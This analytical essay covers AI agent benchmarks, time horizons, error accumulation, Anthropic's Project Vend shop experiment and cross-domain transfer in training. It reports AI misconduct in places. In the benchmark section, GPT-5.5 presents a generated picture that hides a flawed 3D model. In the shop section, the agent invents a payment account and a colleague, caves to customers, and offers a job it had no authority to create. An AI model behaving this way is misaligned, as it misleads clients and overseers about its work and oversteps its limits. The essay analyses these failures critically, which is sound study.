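What a model has to produce probably affects its score more than how long the task takes. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while Remote Labor Index projects involve making films, music and 3D models. In APEX-Agents, models also have to find the relevant documents among unrelated ones, and the designers revised the tasks to make them harder for models. Task length explains the scores poorly, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only a middling score, and models did no worse on the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index.

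The choice of occupations can also change the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They think a benchmark of the best models should concentrate on fields where those models would be most valuable. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. In late November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they considered it bad at software engineering. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a buyer who wanted a programmer.

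Some tests check what the agent did instead of grading a finished document. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test that creates a small simulated company, with customer records, an inbox and spreadsheets, and gives the agent a request from its staff. Software then grades only the data the agent leaves behind, not what the agent reports. In Anthropic's November table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest on this benchmark at 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. The best pass rate on ShellBench, the set of everyday errands described earlier, was somewhat higher.

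Each of these percentages depends on which tasks were chosen and what counted as passing, and both choices can move the score by tens of points. None of them can therefore be taken as the overall share of work that AI can do. Comparing models on one benchmark, under the same conditions, is much safer than comparing scores from different benchmarks.

### Are the tasks too self-contained?

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on GDPval, APEX-Agents or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can take over whole jobs. In all three, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Employees spend much of the day finding out what people want, asking for missing information and revising work after comments. They also need to know the company's policies and goals. Brand and Burnham expect that if models mastered isolated tasks, people would spend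 more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

In one GDPval task, the model has to compile a supervisor's report on an insurance claim for a private investigation firm, using two field reports and some images. A real supervisor might also have to decide whether the two investigators had looked in the right places, phone one of them about a contradiction, and judge how much detail this insurer expects. The benchmark tests only the writing of the report, after someone else has dealt with these matters.

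The argument is strong for employees, and AA-Briefcase supports it. When models had to find their information in thousands of files, the best one completed 3% of the tasks, although other differences between the benchmarks may have contributed to the low score. Mollick (2026) makes a related point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He was very impressed by Fable 5.2 and thinks it almost matches most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he writes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

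The argument is weaker for freelancers. Many of them receive a brief, work alone and send back a file, so an agent with a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would come fairly close to automating the production side of their jobs. They would still have to find clients, agree on the brief and handle complaints. The test is also harder than real freelancing in one respect, because its instructions forbid the agent to ask questions. The researchers checked that each brief was complete, but a freelancer who was unsure what the client meant could ask.

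Research is an especially hard test because the worker has to decide what is worth doing as well as do it. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents take on the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a machine's work on their own question harshly. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, similarly concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a separate test called InnovationEval.

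## Why do models that reason well fail at practical tasks?

An AI model that can explain how to price a product or plan an experiment may still do both badly. Researchers have proposed several causes, including small errors that add up over a long task and a failure to learn on the job. Better reasoning would remove some of these causes, but fixing others would take better scaffolds, more information or experience of the work.

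### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is 90%. If p is the reliability of each step and s is the success rate we want, the longest task the agent can manage has this many steps:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

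An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, so Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

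The formula assumes that the agent is equally reliable throughout and never repairs a mistake, and neither assumption is quite true. Suppose an agent understands nine tasks in ten and errs on 0.1% of their steps, but misreads the tenth and errs on 9.1% of its steps. Its average reliability is 99%, yet it completes 81% of 100-step tasks, because most of its errors fall in tasks that it would have failed anyway. Self-correction also helps, since an agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes is as good as one with 99.9% reliability.

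Making one error can also make a model more likely to make others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from -99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% accurate at every turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

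The models became less reliable as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more of these answers were wrong, the worse the models did at turn 100. Language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Very large models stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when all the earlier answers were right, but past errors still made them worse.

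Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Merely prompting models to write out their reasoning did not fix it. In a second test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5 was right on 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.81%, so a gap of 0.18 percentage points per step led to an 18-fold difference in length. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six numbers.

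These models date from 2025, and the task is artificial, since any spreadsheet would do the sum perfectly. But the experiment shows that a model can know exactly what to do and still fail to keep doing it, a distinction people often miss. Training the model to reason before it answers removes much of that failure.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take over it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and fits a curve to their successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is:

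chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with an 8-hour horizon and b equal to 1 would complete 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists its estimates for public models.

METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information. The update also added open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to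 MIT Technology Review's account, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model with a one-week horizon may still be too unreliable to be given a week's work. In January METR (2026) warned that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and that its methods cannot estimate a 99% horizon. By the earlier formula, if errors were independent, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of roughly 35 minutes.

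The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from under 2 hours to over 20. A larger set of tasks narrowed the range, though METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take. By March, METR found that its results depended increasingly on how it analyzed the data as models passed more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake in the calculation lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

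OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest that accumulating errors do not fully explain why agents fail at long tasks. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (Infobae, 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every hour carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length would square the chance of success, giving 21% for the longer tasks. The much higher actual figure suggests that many failures come from tasks the agents could not have done at any length. However, researchers choose what to delegate, so the long tasks may have been relatively easy. OpenAI warns that such choices may also explain part of the agents' improvement since March, when the two figures were 23% and 13%.

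The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. Each of the three newest models had between 15 and 38 successes, so a slight decline could have gone undetected, but a steep one should have been visible. METR likewise notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a programming job and a model's chance of completing it.

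A likely reason is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how hard it is for a model. A digital artist may spend a day on something that a model finishes in minutes, while a musician can quickly write down a tune that current models cannot transcribe. Accumulated errors also cause failures, especially in software, but they can't be the main cause in such varied work.

### Information that the model does not have

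A model can reason very well and still be wrong if it lacks an important fact. An employee knows which client hates phone calls and which spreadsheet is out of date. Some of this knowledge is scattered among thousands of messages, and nobody has written down the rest. An AI agent usually starts with only its instructions and a folder of files.

METR's tasks avoid much of this difficulty because most are self-contained and need no prior knowledge of a particular company's code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons extrapolated from such benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. He finds that models complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for impossible tasks and faulty tools. The extrapolated horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

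Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, while a specialist who knows the system may be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's testers more than two hours, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. Much of the specialist's advantage is knowledge of the system, which the model lacks.

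OpenAI's agents also do much better at some kinds of work than others. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Missing knowledge could explain the gap, since the readings from a training run are all in one place, while new code has to fit a large system that its engineers know well. These figures aren't enough to confirm that explanation, and the coding tasks may just have been harder.

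Supplying the information doesn't always help. Sinha and colleagues gave their models everything they needed, and the models still lost count. At Epoch AI, Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style and still produced an overcrowded chart. A model that searches better can find the email that settles a question, but if the answer was never written down and only a colleague knows it, somebody has to let the model ask.

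### Software made for people

An agent usually operates a program with buttons and menus by using screenshots. The scaffold takes a screenshot, the model writes an instruction to click on a particular spot, the scaffold clicks there, and the cycle repeats. If the model misreads a small icon, it may pick the wrong tool and spoil a drawing. It also can't see movement between screenshots, which may be why agents still can't test real-time games.

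METR found that time horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because the models see poorly. At that ratio, a model that can handle an eight-hour programming task would manage visual computer tasks of only 5 to 12 minutes.

One project on the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model of the room, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have paid for the work without seeing these flaws.

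Models can sometimes work without the screen, because many professional programs also accept written commands. Nobody has compared the same models on the same projects with and without that option, so it is hard to know how many failures come from poor use of software. Still, poor use of software fits the low scores on 3D modelling and animation better than weak reasoning does.

### Models that overrate finished work

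An agent has to decide when its work is good enough to hand in. The Center for AI Safety tested this kind of judgement when it built an AI judge to replace the people who score the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened the AI's work and the professional's work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its strictness so that its average matched the human judges' average on four older models, then tested it on two new ones.

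The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so it overstated the model's success rate by a factor of about 2.9. It accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.33%. If it assessed all 240 projects, it accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's, and people had rejected at least 28 of those. It was much better at ranking the models, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because checking the work requires using the same software that the tested models struggle with. The judge's acceptance threshold was also based on weaker models, whose mistakes may have been easier to see.

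The Center for AI Safety reports that models tend to be too optimistic about their own work, though the experiment did not measure this. The Center therefore had a second agent act as a critic. This improved the results, but the Center did not say by how much or publish scores without the critic.

A critic helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose one draft in ten is good, and a critic accepts 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 9 good ones and 9 bad ones. If the worker keeps writing new drafts until the critic accepts one, the success rate rises from 10% to 50%. But a critic that misses the same faults as the worker might also accept 90% of the bad drafts, which would leave the success rate at 10%.

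OpenAI's researchers have a similar problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that some apparently finished assignments contained mistakes that took people a lot of work to correct. The agents are still useful. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, although people who build a product may be too generous to it.

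Poor judgement also limits how much a model can improve through training. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, which is easy to provide when software can run the code or check the proof, but much harder for a research plan whose value may take years to become clear. This probably helps explain why models that write good code design poor evaluations.

### Learning on the job

After a week, a new shop assistant knows which customers haggle and which supplier delivers late. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can use what it learns on the job only if that information is in its current input or in notes that the software around it saves and brings back.

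Models can learn from their input to some extent. A model shown three correctly completed forms will usually complete the fourth in the same way. Both this ability and the trouble with the running totals come from continuing patterns in the input, which in the second case included the model's own mistakes. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, but the models that answered directly got worse. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier turns from the input reduced the problem for these models.

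There is little systematic evidence on learning over weeks of work, because most benchmarks start every task from scratch. A high score therefore can't show whether a model would be better at a job in its third month than in its first. METR's set also has no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges. The most detailed evidence on learning over weeks comes from a small shop.

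### The shop run by Claude

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money.

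In a second phase, the companies moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, added tools, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The table lists the main failures with their probable causes and Anthropic's responses. Some of the causes are inferences, since Anthropic did not test them separately.

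| Failure | Probable cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | The agent set prices without research | A stock list that always shows the price paid |
| Promised low prices and fast delivery | It answered before checking | A required check of price and delivery time |
| Gave customers a payment account that did not exist | It made up a detail and did not verify it | A tool that creates payment links |
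| Brought back discounts days after announcing their end | It learned little from experience, and its training made it too eager to please | Stricter instructions and a manager agent |
| Invented a colleague, then claimed it would deliver goods in person | Unknown, but early errors may have led to later ones | No specific repair |

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. A checklist gives an agent some of what experience gives a person, because it lists past mistakes for the agent to check every time. Someone still has to notice each mistake and write the rule, so in this case the people running the experiment did most of the learning.

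The manager was another agent built on the same model, and it helped much less. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item. The manager approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic blames blind spots that both agents shared, which would have kept the manager from catching the other agent's mistakes. A third agent did better with a separate job, designing and ordering printed clothing.

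The agents still made some mistakes. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts, one agent, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The model may well have been able to explain both laws if asked, but nothing in the conversation prompted it to consider them. People also miss the relevance of things they know, as in Stanovich and West's studies of bias.

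The improvement doesn't show which cause mattered most, because Anthropic changed both the model and the tools over the same period, and its employees were getting tired of pressing the agent for bargains. Many of the remaining problems had little to do with ability. Anthropic had trained Claude to be helpful, and suspects this led the agent to treat customers as a kind friend would, even when a shopkeeper would have to refuse them.

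### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so these abilities work without conscious effort and feel simple. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is so recent that people are not yet very good at it, which is why they find it hard.

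The paradox still fits some results. For example, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes, although the model could do programming tasks that take people much longer. People also tend to leave abilities such as seeing out of their estimates of what a job requires, because these abilities feel easy. A job advertisement for an architect does not ask for someone who can see where one wall ends and another begins, because every human applicant can do this.

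But the paradox doesn't always hold. People find ordinary conversation easy, and language models are very good at it, probably because the internet contains an enormous amount of written language. There are far fewer records of how people use their hands. Designing a useful evaluation is hard for people, and models also do it badly. To predict where a model will fail, it helps more to ask whether it had good training examples and clear feedback than whether people find the task hard.

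### What better reasoning can and cannot fix

Failures caused by the model are hard to separate from those caused by its surroundings. Training models to reason before they answered stopped past mistakes from spreading in the running totals, but removing old turns from the input, a change to the scaffold, also helped. A good customer database helps a weaker reasoner, though a better one may keep useful notes without it. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would have to run several models with several scaffolds on the same job, which Anthropic did not do in the shop.

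Still, better reasoning alone could have fixed some of the shop's mistakes, because the agent had all the facts it needed. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to bear the request in mind. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out.

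A more intelligent model could not have worked out what a metal cube had cost if the price was missing from its input and its notes, though it might have asked the wholesaler if the scaffold allowed it to. Nor could it have deduced which employees were likely to make up a story to get a free snack. A human shopkeeper would have learned that by being fooled a few times. The agent could have learned it the same way only if something had recorded who fooled it and included that record in its input the next time those employees asked.

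## Does training in one field improve performance in another?

People who practise a skill get much better at it and somewhat better at closely related skills, but rarely improve at anything else. Schooling may be an exception, since each extra year raises intelligence scores a little. In AI models, training in mathematics alone has improved some other abilities, depending on the training method. For the leading commercial models, it is usually impossible to tell whether training in one field improved performance in another, because their developers do not publish all their training data.

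### Identical elements

Many nineteenth-century teachers defended Latin and geometry by claiming that they strengthened the whole mind, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested this idea by having people practise small tasks. In one, they marked every word on printed pages that contained both an e and an s. Before and after the practice, they did other marking tasks, such as finding words with a different pair of letters. According to Thorndike's later summary, their speed on these tasks improved only 39% as much as on the practised one, and their accuracy only 25% as much.

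From another of these experiments, with just six people, Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improving one mental function need not improve similar ones and may even harm them. Practice at one function improved another only where the two shared identical elements. Learning to add, for example, helps with long multiplication, which includes adding. On this theory, Latin should help with French vocabulary, because many of the words are related, but not with chemistry.

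The theory is hard to refute because nobody has a complete list of the elements in any task. If practice on one task improves performance on another, a defender can always say that the two must have had something in common. The theory is more useful for making predictions. Before training starts, a researcher can list what the two tasks share and predict little transfer if the list is short.

### Chess, music and memory training

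Later researchers looked for far transfer from activities that seem more mentally demanding than marking letters. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. Children who had the lessons scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on average in tests of mathematics, reading and other mental skills, which would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

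However, none of the studies had an ideal design. Most compared the chess players with children who carried on as usual. A child who gets a new activity and an enthusiastic visiting teacher may try harder on the next test, whatever the activity is. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, which spends the same time on another new and enjoyable activity, such as draughts or drama. They should also assign children to the groups at random, because parents who choose chess lessons may differ from those who don't.

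In Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis of 54 studies and almost 7,000 children, the apparent benefit of music training depended on study design. In studies with neither random assignment nor an active control group, training appeared to raise scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. After adjustment for design quality, the effect was roughly zero.

Training in working memory looked more promising, because working memory correlates strongly with reasoning. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on this training. People who trained got better at memory tasks, including some they had not practised. But compared with people who had done some other training, they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

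A large English trial, published the same year, gave about 30 hours of chess lessons to children in 50 of 100 primary schools. The other 50 schools had no special activity, which gave the chess players the advantage that Sala and Gobet worried about. Even so, a year later the chess players were no better at mathematics than children in the other schools.

### Does school raise general ability?

Schooling is the best counterexample. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by between one and five points. More able pupils tend to stay in school longer, so the studies had to separate the effect of schooling from that of ability. Some adjusted for an intelligence test taken before the extra schooling, and their estimate was about 1.2 points a year. Others used laws that raised the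 school-leaving age, which forced some pupils to stay whatever their ability, and their estimate was about 2.1 points. The highest estimate, 5.2 points, came from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who were almost the same age but differed by a year of lessons. Most of these children took the tests while still at school, so part of their advantage may fade.

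These gains are in test scores, and general ability itself may not have risen. This can be tested. If school raised the general factor, the gain on each test should be proportional to the test's loading (its correlation with the factor), so scores on a test with a loading of 0.8 would rise twice as much as scores on one with a loading of 0.4. If school taught particular skills, the gains should depend on what the lessons covered.

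In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary compared these possibilities in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of other tests at about 70. In the best-fitting model, schooling improved scores on certain tests directly, with no effect on the general factor. This was an observational study of one cohort, but the result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's account well. School teaches vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of sorting things into abstract classes, and intelligence tests use all of these.

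The amount of training also differs greatly. A school year contains roughly 900 hours of lessons. If gains in IQ were proportional to hours, 30 hours of training would add between 0.03 and 0.17 points, too little for any trial to detect. The chess and music studies are therefore good evidence against the claim that a short course improves general cognitive ability, but weak evidence about what years of varied training can do. The first stage of a language model's training, which covers every subject people write about, is much more like a full school education than a chess course.

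### Training a model in mathematics only

Researchers can run the experiment directly on models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. The model, Qwen3-14B-Base, is openly available and had not yet been trained to answer questions. One copy learned by imitation. A larger model wrote solutions, the researchers kept those with correct final answers, and the copy learned to reproduce them word by word. Another copy learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and getting a reward when the final answer was right.

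The table shows average scores, in percent, on tests of mathematics and of other subjects. The averages are calculated from the individual test scores because one of the averages printed in the paper doesn't match those scores.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Planning (one test) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
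| Science, programming and medicine (three tests) | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday facts (four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. The copy that learned by reinforcement also improved at nearly everything else, while the one that learned by imitation got much worse at the tests that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in a survey of more than 20 existing models trained to reason. Models trained by reinforcement had kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained by imitation had often lost some.

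The large gain in planning is probably not transfer from mathematics. Huan and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate solutions the larger model had produced without first reasoning at length. This copy improved least in mathematics, by less than five points, yet its planning score rose to 69.3%, the highest of all. If learning mathematics had caused the planning gain, this copy should have had the smallest one. More likely, the original model could already do much of the planning but did not give its answers in the form the test required, and any of the three kinds of training fixed that.

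This affects the paper's main measure, the Transferability Index. For each test it takes the gain as a share of the original score, averages these shares over a group of tests, and divides by the same average for mathematics:

transferability = average relative gain in other tests / average relative gain in mathematics

A test with a starting score near zero dominates an average of percentage gains. The copy trained by reinforcement improved its planning score by 511% and its science score by 35%. Its index for reasoning outside mathematics, calculated from the published scores, is about 84% with the planning test and 15% without it. The copy that learned almost no mathematics has an index of 741%, because the index is divided by the gain in mathematics, which was small for that copy.

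The drop in scores after imitation may also exaggerate how much the model forgot. One test has the model judge, yes or no, whether an answer contains invented information, so guessing would score about 50%. The copy that learned by imitation scored 2.3%. Forgetting facts wouldn't lower a score that far below chance, so the model probably stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it had learned to produce text that looks like a solution to a math problem.

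The remaining gain in science, programming and medicine was nearly ten points after reinforcement, compared with about one point after imitation. Programming contributed most to the difference, with its score rising from 29.7% to 40.6% after reinforcement and falling to 21.9% after imitation. This is decent evidence of transfer, but how far the transfer reaches is debatable. Scientific and programming problems often contain some mathematics, and working through a chain of steps without losing track helps in all of these fields.

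Huan and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement changes the model less than imitation does. Imitation pulls every word towards another model's style, whereas reinforcement makes the model's own best attempts more likely and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Their measurements partly support this. On mathematics problems, the model's internal activity shifted by an average of 8.5 units after reinforcement and 19.2 after imitation. But on the tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though one copy improved on those tests and the other got much worse. The size of the shift therefore can't explain that difference by itself.

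### Language models that control robots

Moving a robot's arm is much further from mathematics than programming is. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave control of simulated and real robots to language models, which they describe as general chat models with no robotics training. In the hardest version of the task, the model set the robot's movements itself, one command at a time. In easier versions, it wrote a program to control the robot or sent commands to a small neural network that could already move it.

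Without such help, the models mostly failed. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, such as putting a plate on a stove, and several models completed none. No model ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. The researchers also paused the simulation while the models were thinking. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models managed less than one every two seconds.

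The models did better when they could write programs. Three Claude models wrote code that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance. Thorndike and Woodworth's rule suggests that the models succeeded because they had practised programming a great deal and the code did the balancing, even though the result looks like transfer from reasoning to movement. They had little to transfer to tasks where they couldn't use programming.

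The specialised networks for moving an arm did far better than language models controlling it directly, and they usually did better alone than with a language model supervising them. Under older language models, the networks lost most of their effectiveness. Newer models were better at recognising when a network's proposed movement would fail, and the best of them reduced the networks' effectiveness only slightly and could help with tasks the networks couldn't do alone.

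Berman and colleagues invented a game, TwinFlipper, that no model could have practised. The player moves two flippers to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. In this game and in balancing a pendulum, old and new Claude models did about equally well on their first attempt, with the two oldest slightly ahead. The newer models improved much more on later attempts, once they had seen the results of earlier ones. Mythos Preview was an exception, and often did well at the pendulum straight away. General improvement seems to have helped the models learn a new task faster rather than start out better at it, which is also how Schmidt and Hunter thought general ability works in people.

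Progress in robotics has been fast since then, at least on one benchmark. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In one, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. In another, it watches a second robot put things into a basket and must repeat the order. Twelve tasks change the lighting and background and scatter up to 25 irrelevant objects over the table. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.4% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%.

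Anthropic ran this test itself, and its table omits how the models controlled the robot. Berman and colleagues found that a score depends as much on the control method as on the model. If all four models used the same controls, their ranking is meaningful, but their scores can't be compared with those from other laboratories. The result also covers only the simulation, while RoboDojo also has 18 tasks with real robots, where motors make errors and camera images blur.

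Better vision may be one cause of the jump. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, while Fable 5.1 scored only 44.8%. But GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% and was hardly better with the robot than Fable 5.1, so good vision was evidently not enough for these tasks, though it may be necessary.

Practice could also explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues released their software in July, along with 100 training recordings of simple pick-and-place movements, so a developer could easily have trained on RoboDojo or something like it before November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among the models' achievements, but either transfer or practice could have produced that progress.

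### Cyber skills as a by-product

The most prominent claim of transfer in a commercial model concerns computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skills emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

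The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, soon confirmed that the skills were real. It used a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

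The Institute's test does not show where the skill came from. The only source on that is Anthropic, and its phrase "not explicitly" leaves considerable room for indirect training. The public text a model learns from includes many reports of security flaws, and a model that practises repairing software also practises finding its faults. Anthropic may be right that it set no exercises in attacking networks, but the model may still have had plenty of relevant practice.

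If a model's skill at exploiting software flaws comes from training in programming, this is closer to near transfer than it first appears, because finding a flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it involve much of the same work. By Thorndike and Woodworth's rule, a model that becomes excellent at programming should also become good at exploiting flaws, but the rule gives no reason to expect it to become good at running a shop.

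The April statement also covers only Mythos Preview, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 or 5.2 to find software flaws. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

### Transfer or practice?

AI developers now train their models on simulated workplaces. These are programs that imitate an office's files, websites and software, set the model a task, and score the result. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a chain of suppliers that build these programs, for instance to teach models to navigate a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. Developers also pay doctors and scientists to write questions and example answers.

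*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI used the same underlying model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. On this account, all of the improvement over 18 months came from this later stage of training, in which the developer chooses the tasks.

Developers don't publish the list of tasks they train their models on, so outsiders can't tell how to interpret a new score. When Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index, the model may have become better at work in general, or it may have been trained specifically to make animations and floor plans. Keeping the benchmark's projects private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar projects.

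Comparing a model's gains on many tests might give a hint of whether they come from general capability. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise in general capability multiplies a model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) on every benchmark, and the factor is larger for benchmarks with steeper slopes. If we treat each score as a success rate, the odds rose from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 by a factor of 1.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, 3.2 on the Remote Labor Index and 4.9 on RoboDojo. A rise in general capability alone could produce all three gains, but only if RoboDojo's slope were almost four times as steep as that of Humanity's Last Exam.

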